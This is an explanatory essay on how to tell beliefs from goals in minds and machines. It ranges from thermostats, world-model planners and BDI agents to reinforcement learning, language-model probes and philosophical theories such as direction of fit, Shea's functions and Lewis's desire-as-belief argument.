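# Cognitive and conative representations: telling what a system believes from what it wants

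## Beliefs, goals and their counterparts in machines

People, animals and some machines act on two kinds of internal state. Cognitive representations, such as beliefs, are supposed to match the world, while conative representations, such as desires and goals, are supposed to make the world match them. Both kinds can involve the same concept. One AI system might believe that a war has begun while another aims to start one, and a researcher who found only that the concept *war* was active in a system could not tell which of these attitudes it had. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) uses this contrast to argue that interpreting an AI system requires knowing its attitudes, such as believing and wanting, as well as its concepts.

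*Conative Phenomenology* traces the division between cognitive and conative states back to Plato's *Republic* and the old split between the intellect and the will. Mainstream philosophy of mind now takes belief as the basic cognitive state and desire as the basic conative one, and treats other states as combinations of the two. On this view, being glad that it rained is believing that it rained and wanting it to have rained, while being disappointed that it rained is having the same belief but wanting it not to have rained.

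A representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, and its content is whatever it stands for. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) gives the example of a person who sees an approaching cab. The person enters a state whose content is the cab, and can then hail it or get out of its way. Content can be wrong, as when a scrub jay represents its buried food as being somewhere it isn't.

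An attitude is the stance a system takes toward a content. Belief and desire are the standard examples, and supposition is another. Someone can suppose that it is raining, to work out whether the match would be cancelled, without believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. So finding a content inside a system is not enough to tell whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it.

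According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true exactly when things are as the believer thinks they are, whereas a desire is satisfied exactly when things turn out as the person wants. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Martínez draws a similar distinction between "indicative" content, which informs whatever receives it, and "imperative" content, which gets the receiver to make the content happen. Like an order, an imperative representation can be faulty without misdescribing anything.

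### How a belief and a desire produce an action

According to the most widely held theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Suppose Janet wants a yellow mango. If she believes there is one in the fridge, she is disposed to go to the fridge; if she believes she has run out, she is disposed to try the shop or ask a friend. Her desire is the same in both cases, but what she is disposed to do depends on her beliefs. She may still do nothing, because she wants something else more or because she is asleep. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that an account like this identifies desire by the role it plays together with belief, not by a feeling. The account can therefore extend to machines without first settling whether they feel anything.

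A person can bring about an outcome without having it as a goal. Donald Davidson, whose view is summarized in the University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, gives the example of someone who flips a light switch and thereby alerts a burglar. The person turned on the light intentionally but did not intentionally alert the burglar, because they wanted the light on and believed that flipping the switch would do it, but had no such desire and belief about alerting a burglar. Davidson called this pairing of desire and belief a "primary reason" and held that it causes the action.

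Both halves of the pair have numerical versions. Credence is how probable someone takes a thing to be, and utility is how strongly they prefer it. Suppose a commuter has a credence of 0.25 in rain, and puts a utility of 10 on staying dry with nothing to carry, 8 on staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 on getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella behind is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 on average. Taking it is worth 8, so the umbrella comes along. If the credence in rain drops to 0.1, leaving it behind is worth 9 and the umbrella stays at home. But it also stays at home if the credence remains at 0.25 and umbrellas become more of a nuisance, so that the 8 falls to 7. An onlooker would see a commuter without an umbrella either way. (The figures themselves mean little outside the comparison: as Chalmers notes, degrees of desire have no obvious absolute scale.)

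Beliefs also generate new goals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. A chess player who wants to win and judges that moving the queen to f8 would win acquires the instrumental goal of making that move. If the player notices that the move loses, the instrumental goal disappears but the goal of winning remains. A person can want the same thing in both ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

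### The thermostat

A thermostat is about the simplest device with counterparts of both beliefs and goals. In Chalmers's example, it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Suppose a digital thermostat stores these as two numbers in the same format. An engineer who read its memory without the wiring diagram would find a 60 and a 70 but could not tell which was the measurement and which was the target.

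A thermostat's measured temperature and target temperature differ in where they come from and how the device uses them. A sensor records the measurement, which changes with the room's temperature. The householder sets the target, which stays at 70 however warm or cold the room is. The controller then acts on the difference between the two, as Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* explains. If the room is at 60, the difference is 70 − 60 = 10, so the gas valve opens and the furnace runs. The room warms until the measurement is slightly above 70, the furnace shuts off, the room cools to slightly below 70, and the cycle repeats. If the two numbers were swapped, with a measurement of 70 and a target of 60, the difference would be −10 and the furnace would stay off.

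When the room reaches 70 degrees, a thermostat's measurement and its target are the same number, and both have the content *the temperature is 70 degrees*. They still have different jobs. If someone opens a window and lets in cold air, the measurement falls but the target stays at 70.

The two numbers, the measurement and the target, can also go wrong independently. John McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. Turning the dial down could make the bed just as cold. The person in bed would feel no difference, but would fix a bad measurement by moving the control and a bad target by turning the dial.

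McCarthy, a pioneer of AI research, used the thermostat as a limiting case of belief, like the number one in arithmetic (a stone would be zero), though he did not think anyone needs the word "belief" to understand a thermostat. He also divided up its states differently from Chalmers, allowing it exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. These beliefs partly incorporate the target, since a temperature is "too cold" only relative to a setting. Chalmers grants that a thermostat may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, and makes only the weaker suggestion that it has representations and goals. The terms "cognitive representation" and "conative representation" are useful in the same way, because they describe what states do and leave open whether the thing that has them has a mind.

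### Where the two kinds sit in AI systems

Some AI systems, like a thermostat, represent the state of the world separately from the goal. The clearest case is a planner with a world model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines a world model as one that predicts the next state from the current state and a candidate action. The planner chains these predictions to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, and a separate cost function scores the predicted end state against the goal.

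In the planner that *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes, the goal is a picture. One encoder turns both the current view and the goal image into grids of numbers, with 256 patches and 1,280 numbers for each patch, or *n* = 327,680 numbers in all. The basic cost of a plan is the average squared difference between the numbers for the predicted end state, *p*, and the numbers for the goal, *g*:

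$$\text{cost} = \frac{(p_1-g_1)^2 + (p_2-g_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n-g_n)^2}{n}$$

This repeats the thermostat's subtraction 327,680 times, then squares the differences and averages them. The planner searches over action sequences, carries out the first action of the one it selects, then makes a new observation and replans. The encodings of the observation and the goal have the same format, as the 60 and the 70 do. But the designers know which is which, and they can replace the goal image without changing the world model.

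*WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system with a similar division. It uses a world model learned from a few hours of unstructured play data and an optional reward model to score outcomes. The paper contrasts this with behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns a single policy from human demonstrations that maps sensory input to actions. A cloned policy may work well, but it has no separate part that an engineer could label "facts" or "objective". The divided design also lets its builders locate faults. Their world model sometimes hallucinated during planning, and they reduced the problem by adding a component that proposes actions for the planner to consider. The fault was in the predictions, which a different objective would not have made more accurate.

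In belief-desire-intention programs, the code itself labels which representations are beliefs, which are desires and which are intentions. Michael Bratman and colleagues first proposed the architecture, borrowing from a philosophical account of humans as planning agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes its cycle. A belief revision function updates the stored beliefs so that old entries do not contradict new percepts from the sensors. An option-generation function then produces desires based on the updated beliefs and current intentions. A filter selects the desires that seem achievable, and these become intentions, the goals the agent has adopted. Each intention triggers a plan, usually one that a programmer wrote in advance. Intentions must be consistent with each other, although desires may conflict. A delivery robot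 could hold both "recharge now" and "deliver the parcel now" as desires, but would have to drop or postpone one before acting. A programmer can find out what the robot believes or is trying to do by printing its stored beliefs and intentions, although the beliefs may be incomplete or false.

Reinforcement learning has no such list, though people easily mistake the reward for one. A system acts, a training program scores the results with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the system is a neural network, the algorithm adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In many set-ups the network never receives the reward as an input, so the developers can delete the scoring code after training and the network will act as before.

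The reward belongs to the training process, while a goal, if there is one, would be a state inside the trained network that represents some outcome and selects actions because they lead to it. Suppose the training program gives a warehouse robot one point for each box that reaches the blue shelf. The finished network might represent *boxes on the blue shelf* and steer towards that outcome. If the blue shelf was always the one nearest the door in training, the network might instead represent *boxes on the shelf nearest the door*. Or it might represent no outcome and simply link camera views to movements that scored well in training. All three networks could earn the same reward.

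Timothy Schroeder, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, ties desire more closely to learning. He holds that an organism desires something when it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. But the organism itself has to do the representing, and in the warehouse a program outside the network awards the points. Designers can also give a learned controller an explicit place for its goal. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) explains that goal-conditioned control takes the desired outcome as an input, whereas other designs build each objective into a separate policy.

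No part of a language model is labelled as holding beliefs or goals. The model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. For each input, it computes a new set of internal numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Its weights stay fixed after training. Chalmers suggests that if a network has attitudes, those at work at a given moment would be in the activations, and standing ones, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

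A language model does not receive facts and aims separately. "Find the cheapest flight" and "the cheapest flight leaves at six" both enter as text, and the same layers turn them into activations. Developers often mark which passages come from them and which from the user, but these marks don't indicate whether a passage describes the world or sets a target. Training doesn't settle the matter either. The training procedure scores how accurately the model predicts words, and Chalmers describes word prediction as the model's "initial goal". But accurate prediction plays the same role here as the reward did in the warehouse example, which leaves open what the trained network represents.

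To find out what a network represents, researchers have to look inside it. One of their most common tools is the probe, a small classifier that they train to read a chosen piece of information from the network's activations. For example, they record the activations produced by pictures of cats and by other pictures, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. This requires examples with known answers, which are easy to collect for cats but much harder for goals, because nobody has an independent record of what a network's goals were.

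## What makes a representation a belief or a goal

To label a state inside a network as a goal, we first need to know what makes a state a goal. Philosophers have tried to distinguish beliefs from goals by whether the state or the world should change when the two disagree, by what causes the state and what it causes, and by the job that evolution, learning or a designer gave it. A digital thermostat is a convenient test for these ideas because nobody disputes which of its numbers is the measured temperature and which is the target. A good account should let an engineer who has lost the wiring diagram tell the two apart.

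### Direction of fit

The best-known illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. But suppose the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine. He can't correct this by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list, because the mistake is "in the man's performance" (Anscombe, quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record, and he should change the word.

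A belief is like a detective's record of what a shopper buys, while a desire is like the shopper's own list. On the normative reading of direction of fit, a mismatch with the world is a fault in a belief but not in a desire. Some versions add that the world ought to change to fit the desire. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, finds this addition much harder to accept, since people have plenty of desires that nobody ought to satisfy.

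Suppose the thermostat's room is really at 65 degrees. The measurement of 60 is wrong, and somebody should recalibrate the sensor. The target of 70 doesn't match the room either, but it isn't wrong, and the furnace should run. These verdicts depend on knowing what the thermostat is for. Both numbers are five degrees away from the room's temperature, so without the wiring diagram we couldn't tell from the mismatch which one needed correcting.

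Sobel and Copp raise a similar objection to the normative reading as a theory of people. A mismatch with the world makes a belief false but only leaves a desire unsatisfied. To apply the rule, one must already know which states can be true and which can only be satisfied, and that is the difference the rule was supposed to explain. They also think the rule has the order of explanation backwards. Beliefs ought to track the world because of what beliefs are, just as murder is wrong because of other facts about the killing. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, disagrees and argues that normative relations are what distinguish beliefs from desires.

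In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (1994) tried to describe the difference between beliefs and desires without saying what ought to change when they don't match the world. A belief that *p*, where *p* is any state of affairs, tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive the same perception and disposes the person to bring *p* about. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it when they see an empty shelf. If they also wanted the milk to be there, they go on wanting it and may walk to the shop.

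Suppose a simple thermostat's memory holds two numbers, 60 and 70. An engineer can tell which is the belief and which is the goal by warming the sensor to 65 degrees with a hairdryer. The belief changes from 60 to 65, while the goal stays at 70 and keeps the furnace running.

People's beliefs and desires don't always fit Smith's test. In one of Sobel and Copp's examples, Fred is sure it will not rain. He sees black clouds, agrees that it looks like rain, and stays sure. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. By Smith's test, neither has a belief. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but her desire for them to win disappears whenever they start to lose. By Smith's test, her desire behaves like a belief that they will win. Law adds a case from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women typically rated their health as better than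 men did, although they were no healthier. Sen's explanation was that the women had adapted to knowing that they would get less health care. If so, they had stopped wanting more care because they saw that they would not get it.

Smith said only that beliefs *tend* to disappear. Perhaps Fred's belief has this tendency but something blocks it, just as sugar is soluble even if a particular lump stays whole because the water is already saturated. Law considers this reply and rejects it because of visual illusions. A lecturer draws two lines, measures them, and then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer. The lecturer still believes that the lines are equal, and Law sees no reason to think that this belief has even a tendency to disappear. Sobel and Copp make the same point about experienced drivers, who see what look like puddles on a hot, dry road but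 have no tendency to think that the road is wet.

A defender could answer that the driver's belief *would* give way if the driver had never learned about mirages. That seems true, but then the test works only for perceptions that a person accepts as accurate. Accepting a perception as accurate is itself a belief, so the definition would be circular. One version of Smith's definition, which Bromwich quotes, has this problem because it describes the triggering state as "a perception that not p", and people don't normally count as perceiving that a road is wet unless they believe it is. "A perception with the content that not *p*" avoids the circularity, because someone can have such a perception and dismiss it as an illusion, but it also makes the mirage a counterexample again. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) also treats the circularity as one of the two main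 threats to the whole approach.

Sobel and Copp try to repair the test by letting any state with the content that not-*p* count as the trigger. This fails too, because a desire can also disappear in the presence of a state with the opposite content. For example, someone who becomes satisfied with never having seen Paris may stop wanting to see it. Smith also used betting to test for difficult desires. Someone who wants *p* should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers *p* as the prize. But Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents on the field, and no lottery can award that.

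The circularity is less of a problem for the thermostat, because the engineer can identify the sensor's signal by its voltage without calling it a belief. But the counterexamples still apply. Some thermostats might reject any reading that jumps by 20 degrees in a few seconds, treating it as a sensor failure. The measurement would then stay at 60 despite the hairdryer, just as the driver's belief survives the mirage. An energy-saving model might lower its own target after failing to reach it for an hour, much as Sue gives up on the 49ers. The hairdryer test would misclassify both the measurement that stays fixed and the target that changes.

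Lloyd Humberstone (1992), in *Direction of Fit*, located the difference in what people intend about their own states. Someone who believes that *p* intends not to believe it if it is false. Someone who wants *p* intends that *p* should come about, given that they want it. If B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not" and the slash for "given that", the two intentions are:

$$\text{belief: Intend}(\neg Bp \,/\, \neg p) \qquad\qquad \text{desire: Intend}(p \,/\, Wp)$$

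Humberstone's account handles Fred well, since he has no intention of believing the day will be dry if it is going to rain. He just doesn't think it will rain. The account does worse with a former smoker who wants a cigarette but firmly intends not to have one, and Humberstone accepted that "intend" was too strong a word for such cases. An intention is also a goal-like state, so the account explains both belief and desire using something from the desire side. Gregory argues that the account has a problem like the standard one for Smith's. In the thermostat's case, the only relevant intentions belong to the people who made it. The thermostat has no intentions about its own numbers, so on this account neither number is anything like a belief or a desire.

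### Causal role

Sobel and Copp think that beliefs and desires each have several causal roles, and that responding to contrary perceptions is only one of them. They don't rule out telling beliefs from desires by their causes and effects.

Perception, testimony and inference all produce beliefs, and a belief can serve almost any purpose. A guest who wants to get home can use the belief that the last train leaves at eleven, and so can a host who wants the guest to stay. A desire, by contrast, sets a particular end, and the agent uses whichever beliefs bear on that end, as Janet used her beliefs about the fridge and the shop when she wanted a mango.

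These links are only tendencies. In *The Nature of Motivation*, Noggle (1997) points out that people constantly acquire instrumental goals, but they also believe that exercise would do them good and fail to get motivated. A theory has to allow for both. Noggle also describes a rival view on which desires are unnecessary. Suppose someone wants a promotion, believes that finishing a report would help, and so comes to want to finish it. On the rival view, the person could start instead from a *belief* that there is reason to bring the promotion about. Together with the same belief about the report, this would produce a belief that there is reason to finish the report, which would move the person to act. The chain from ends to means has the same shape in both cases, so an observer who saw only that chain could not tell whether it started from a belief or a desire. The observer would also have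 to find out whether the starting state responds to evidence.

Holistic theories therefore look at many features together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article by Timothy Schroeder lists eight that are typical of desire. Five of them concern how a creature relates to a particular thing that it desires:

- It is disposed to do whatever it believes would bring the thing about.
- It is disposed to take pleasure when the thing seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be.
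- It is disposed to believe that the thing is good.
- It is disposed to attend to reasons for having it.
- Information about whether the thing is so tends to capture its attention.

The remaining features are that creatures generally desire what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure rather than pain. A desire need not have all eight features, only enough of them, and how many are enough is often somewhat vague. Functionalists look for an internal state that plays these roles. Interpretationists apply the list to the behaviour of the whole creature and don't require a separate state for each desire, so their version doesn't help an engineer who wants to classify two stored numbers as beliefs or desires.

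The thermostat's 70 has a thin version of the first feature, since it leads the device to bring the room to 70. It arguably has something like the last of the five as well, because the device keeps checking the temperature. It has nothing like pleasure or a belief about what is good. Still, the 60 doesn't lead the device to bring the room to 60, and that difference is enough to tell the two numbers apart. A basic thermostat lacks the wider pattern of many beliefs serving many ends, because it has only one measurement and one target. A more elaborate model might also use the measurement to sound a frost alarm, and reach its target with either a furnace or a heat pump.

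Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that that sort of flexibility is what makes a state represent an outcome at all. Ward reasons that such representations explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions change. A state in the brain's premotor cortex can represent grasping because it can produce a grasp with different fingers or from a different starting position. The firing of a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but in only one way, so Ward calls it a "trigger" and denies that it represents a command. A state that represents an outcome need not actually produce different behaviours, as long as it would if, say, an obstacle blocked the arm's usual path.

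Ward also denies that the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with a pair of spinning arms, represents how far the valve should open, since the arms can move the valve only through one linkage. By the same reasoning, the 70 in a thermostat would be a representation if the thermostat can turn on either a furnace or a heat pump, and a trigger if it can only open a gas valve. But this depends on how finely one counts behaviours, because if running the furnace for five minutes and running it for ten are different behaviours, the 70 in the simpler thermostat would be a representation too. Ward discusses the same difficulty for a heart that can beat 80 or 90 times a minute and sketches two replies, though Ward sees drawbacks in both. Either what counts as a different behaviour depends on the purpose of the explanation, or two behaviours are different only if the part of the system that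 uses the state treats them differently.

### Biological and learned function

A state's current effects can be a poor guide to whether it is a belief or a desire. In an example by Dennis Stampe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way would cause a double fault, and the thought makes the player nervous enough to serve that way. The belief causes a double fault, but the player doesn't want one. Theories based on function can account for this case because causing double faults is not the belief's function.

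A belief still has its function when it fails to perform it, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Karen Neander argues that scientists already rely on this idea when they use brain damage to work out how normal vision works. They need a notion of function that allows for malfunction and a notion of representation that allows for error.

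Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, uses the terms "descriptive" and "directive" for what Martínez calls indicative and imperative. (The title refers to representations that are both at once.) In Millikan's theory, a state's function, or what it is supposed to do, is whatever earlier states of its kind did that helped creatures survive and reproduce, and so explains why creatures still have such states. Fred's belief about the rain is then a belief because it comes from a system whose function is to track how things are, even if the system is doing that badly today. Sue's short-lived enthusiasm can count as a desire for a similar reason.

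Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends this approach to learning and design. On his account, internal states get their content from how they help a system perform its tasks. An outcome is one of a system's tasks if the system can produce it across a range of conditions, and either evolution, learning or the system's own survival has kept the system producing it, or someone designed the system to produce it. Roughly, a state is descriptive if it helps by corresponding to a condition that already holds, and directive if it helps by bringing a condition about.

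On this account, the thermostat's two numbers differ because its designers included one to track the room's temperature and the other to set the temperature the thermostat should bring the room to. McCarthy's electric blanket, with its control left on the radiator, still has a measurement, though a useless one. So does the thermostat that ignores the hairdryer. One objection is that examining a device isn't enough to determine its function. The engineer also has to know something about its history, and two physically identical devices could have different functions. Philosophers usually raise this objection with Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Because Swampman has no history of selection or learning, a strictly historical theory implies that he has no beliefs or desires, even while he walks to the kitchen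 and makes lunch. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary on Shea's book, challenges the reliance on function and defends "content without function".

A historical account also raises the question of why evolution would produce either kind of representation, since animals can do a lot with reflexes alone. In *Efficient Cognition* (2018), Armin Schulz answers that representations save effort. Suppose an animal can detect a predator by any of 40 sights, sounds and smells, and has five responses to adjust. Wiring every sign to every response takes 40 × 5 = 200 connections. If all the signs instead feed into one cognitive representation, *predator nearby*, which then controls the responses, the animal needs only 40 + 5 = 45. If one of the responses stops working, the animal has to change one connection instead of 40.

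In Schulz's account, conative representations also reduce how much an animal must store to guide its actions. An animal that represents what it wants can work out what to do in each situation, so it doesn't need a separate instruction for every one. But working things out takes time and attention, so reflexes remain better where speed matters or where the right response hardly ever varies.

A thermostat could also work without a stored target. Its memory could hold a table with an instruction for each whole degree from 40 to 90: "open the valve" below 70 and "close the valve" at 70 or above. The table would need 51 entries in place of one number and a subtraction, and the householder would have to edit it to change the setting. It would keep the room just as warm, but the engineer would not find a target of 70 stored in the memory.

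### What a goal is a goal of

Even if the engineer knows that a state is a goal, it can be hard to say what the goal is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Owning a cup of tea probably wouldn't satisfy her, nor would drinking one in ten years. If someone brought her tea laced with arsenic, she might well protest that this wasn't what she wanted. Nora can explain what she wants, but for a creature that can't, we can look for the content of its goal in three obvious places: what the state tends to bring about, which of its effects led selection or training to favour it, and what would end the pursuit.

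Accounts of what makes a representation a belief or a goal can give different answers for the same animal. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. Suppose an experimenter flicks lead pellets past it, and the frog swallows them as readily as flies until its stomach is full.

The frog's state, judged by its present effects, has the goal of catching small, dark, moving things. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) fits this reading, since it reports that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food if the food doesn't move. But if a goal were whatever a state tends to bring about, failure would be hard to make sense of. A person who keeps trying to give up smoking but always ends up smoking more would have the goal of smoking more.

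If we judge by its history, the state that makes a frog snap has the goal of getting food. Snapping spread among the frog's ancestors because it fed them, so a frog that fills up on lead has failed to achieve that goal. But catching food and catching small, dark, moving things went together in the ancestral pond, so selection favoured both, and the history doesn't settle which one is the goal. Philosophers have argued for decades about the matching question of what the frog's visual state *describes*. Millikan emphasizes what the state has to correspond to for the frog to benefit, which is food. Neander emphasizes what the visual system has the function of responding to, which is something small, dark and moving. So two people can agree on a frog's entire evolutionary history and still disagree about what its visual state represents.

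If a goal is whatever ends the pursuit, the frog's goal is a full stomach, whatever fills it. Bertrand Russell defended a view of this kind in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), where the purpose of behaviour is the result that ends it and leaves the animal at rest. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and somebody punched him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, this view would imply that he had wanted the punch. The same problem arises for a thermostat, since a lit match held under the sensor shuts off the furnace in a freezing room without being the thermostat's target.

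A better version would count only endings in which the creature registers that it has got what it was after. *The "Guise of the Ought-to-Be"* (Lauria, 2017) discusses a principle of this sort, "the death of desire", according to which a desire ends when the person takes it to be satisfied. The revised version excludes the punch, but it requires a way to identify what the creature believes, so the content of its goal now depends on the content of its beliefs. It also doesn't exclude the match, because the thermostat registers 70 degrees and stops, as it would in a warm room.

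Ward's requirement of flexibility means first asking whether the frog's state is a goal at all. If a moving dot sets off only one fixed flick of the tongue, the state behind it is a trigger, and there is no goal content to dispute. If the same state can also make the frog turn, creep forward or go round a stone, the outcome these movements share is a reasonable first guess at the goal's content. That guess can still be too coarse, because the movements might all end with a fly in the frog's mouth, and a fly is both food and a small, dark, moving thing. Only a case that has one without the other, like the pellets, can show which of them the frog's movements follow.

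The warehouse robot is in the same position as the frog. In training, the blue shelf was always the one nearest the door. Suppose someone moves the blue shelf to the far wall, and the robot keeps filling whichever shelf is nearest the door until its camera shows no more boxes. Its present effects suggest the goal *boxes on the shelf nearest the door*. The scoring rule gave points for deliveries to the blue shelf, though every delivery that earned a point was also to the nearest shelf. The robot stops when there are *no boxes in view*, which would also be the case if someone threw a sheet over them. Predicting what the robot will do in a new building requires knowing what steers it now, but whether it has malfunctioned depends on what its makers trained it to do.

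## Whether beliefs and goals can be separated

The assumption that a goal is different from a belief is open to challenge. It was not in question for the frog and the warehouse robot, where the difficulty was identifying the goal. Some philosophers hold that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. Some animal signals seem to function as reports and commands at once. One family of theories explains all behaviour by prediction, without desires. A trained neural network may also have no part that holds its goal.

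### Desires as beliefs about what is good

The Humean view, named after David Hume, is that beliefs and desires are cleanly divided, so no belief commits anyone to any desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, quote David Lewis's version: "Any values can go with any credences." *Desire Beyond Belief* describes an opposing position, on which an anti-Humean might insist that believing something to be good requires a matching desire for it. If every desire were a belief that something is good, a researcher who had found all of a system's beliefs would also have found its goals.

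Lewis took Hume's side, and in *Desire as Belief* (1988) he turned the opposing view into an equation in order to refute it. Let *A* be any proposition, such as "the council will build the bridge", and let *A*° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that *A* would be good. If *V* measures how much a person wants something and *P* how probable they think it is, the thesis is:

$$V(A) = P(A^{\circ})$$

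A resident who is 70% sure that the bridge would be good therefore wants it to degree 0.7.

The refutation also assumes that learning that *A* is true should not change how much one wants *A*, which Bradley and List (2009) call the invariance requirement in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. *V* measures how welcome the bridge would be, not how hard the resident would work to get it, so the requirement is compatible with the fact that people stop pursuing what they already have. In the decision theory that Lewis used, the value of the bridge is the average value of all the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely each would be if the council built it. Learning that the council will build it does not change those weights.

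The conflict follows in four steps:

1. Before the resident learns *A*, the equation says that *V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*°).
2. After the resident learns *A*, the equation still holds, but with the updated probability. The new value of *A* is *P*(*A*° | *A*), the probability that *A* would be good given that *A* is true.
3. By invariance, the new value equals the old one.
4. So *P*(*A*° | *A*) = *P*(*A*°).

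The last line means that whether the council builds the bridge must have no bearing on whether the bridge would be good. That could be true for the resident this morning, but it must remain true after anything the resident might learn. Suppose the resident gives a probability of 0.5 to the proposition that the council will build the bridge and 0.5 to the proposition that the bridge would be good, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A well-informed friend now says only that at least one of the propositions is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, and each of the other three now has a probability of 1/3.

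| | Bridge would be good | Bridge would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Council will build it | 1/4 → 1/3 | 1/4 → 1/3 |
| Council will not build it | 1/4 → 1/3 | 1/4 → 0 |

The probability that the bridge would be good is now 2/3, so by the equation the resident wants it to degree 2/3. If the resident then learns that the council will build it, only the top row is left, and that probability falls to 1/2. The equation now sets the desire at 1/2, but invariance requires it to stay at 2/3.

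Bradley and List use the opposite hint, that the two propositions are not both true. The probability that the bridge would be good then starts at 1/3 and falls to zero when a resident learns that the council will build it. A resident can avoid the problem only by already being certain, either about what the council will do or about whether the bridge would be good. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* argues that an agent would have to be peculiar, either opinionated or indifferent, to satisfy the equation for every proposition.

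Huw Price replied in 1989 that the equation uses the wrong probability. If the council tends to build only what the town needs, its decision to build is evidence that the bridge would be good. The resident's desire should therefore match the probability that the bridge would be good *given that the council builds it*, or *V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*° | *A*). In the example, this probability is 1/2 at the start and stays at 1/2 after the friend's hint and the council's announcement, so the conflict disappears.

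Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. If there is a 0.6 chance that the bridge would be very good, worth 10, and a 0.4 chance that it would be only slightly good, worth 2, its expected goodness is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If goodness could only be 1 or 0, this would reduce to Price's formula. A defender probably needs more than two levels of goodness, because *Desire, expectation, and invariance* refutes every two-level version of the thesis without assuming invariance. Versions with many levels are consistent with decision theory, as long as the contents of propositions about value are not fixed.

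Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek asked whether Lewis's result depends on his choice of decision theory. They suggested that an anti-Humean might avoid the result by switching to causal decision theory, which values an act for what it would cause and ignores what it would merely be evidence for. Switching is probably not an easy solution, since a similar conflict can be constructed in causal decision theory.

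Bradley and List keep the original equation but restrict what it applies to. They treat each possible world as a pair of ordinary facts (what the council builds) and evaluative facts (what is good). If the probability of a world is the probability of its ordinary facts multiplied by the probability of its evaluative facts, then learning ordinary facts never changes any belief about what is good. The equation and invariance can then both hold, however many ordinary facts the resident learns. The friend's hint causes trouble because it concerns both kinds of fact.

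Plenty of real news also mixes them, and in those cases Bradley and List would give up invariance. They imagine someone who is poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump, and who would therefore like high jumping to count for more in what makes a good athlete. On learning that they will run a fast 100 metres, they might prefer that it count for less. *Desire, expectation, and invariance* goes further, arguing that invariance contradicts the standard formulation of the theory Lewis used. Richard Jeffrey's version of that theory conventionally assigns a value of zero to anything certain, because it can no longer be good or bad news, so learning *A* would generally change the value of *A*.

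Lewis therefore refuted one equation, but the idea behind it survives in other forms. These don't show that desires are beliefs either. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his formula. A Humean can treat the "goodness" of the bridge as a summary of what the resident already wants, and an anti-Humean can treat it as a fact about which the resident has beliefs, without changing the arithmetic.

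Some anti-Humeans propose a single state that is both a belief and a motivation, which J. E. J. Altham nicknamed a "besire". On this view, when a kind person sees that a stranger struggling with a suitcase needs help, seeing this is already being moved to help. Smith's test would count against such a state if the belief and the motivation had the same content *p*, because the state would have to both disappear and persist when the person perceived that not-*p*. But here the contents differ. The person believes that *the stranger needs help* and is moved to bring it about that *the stranger gets help*. Seeing that nobody has helped yet is no evidence against the belief, so the state can persist.

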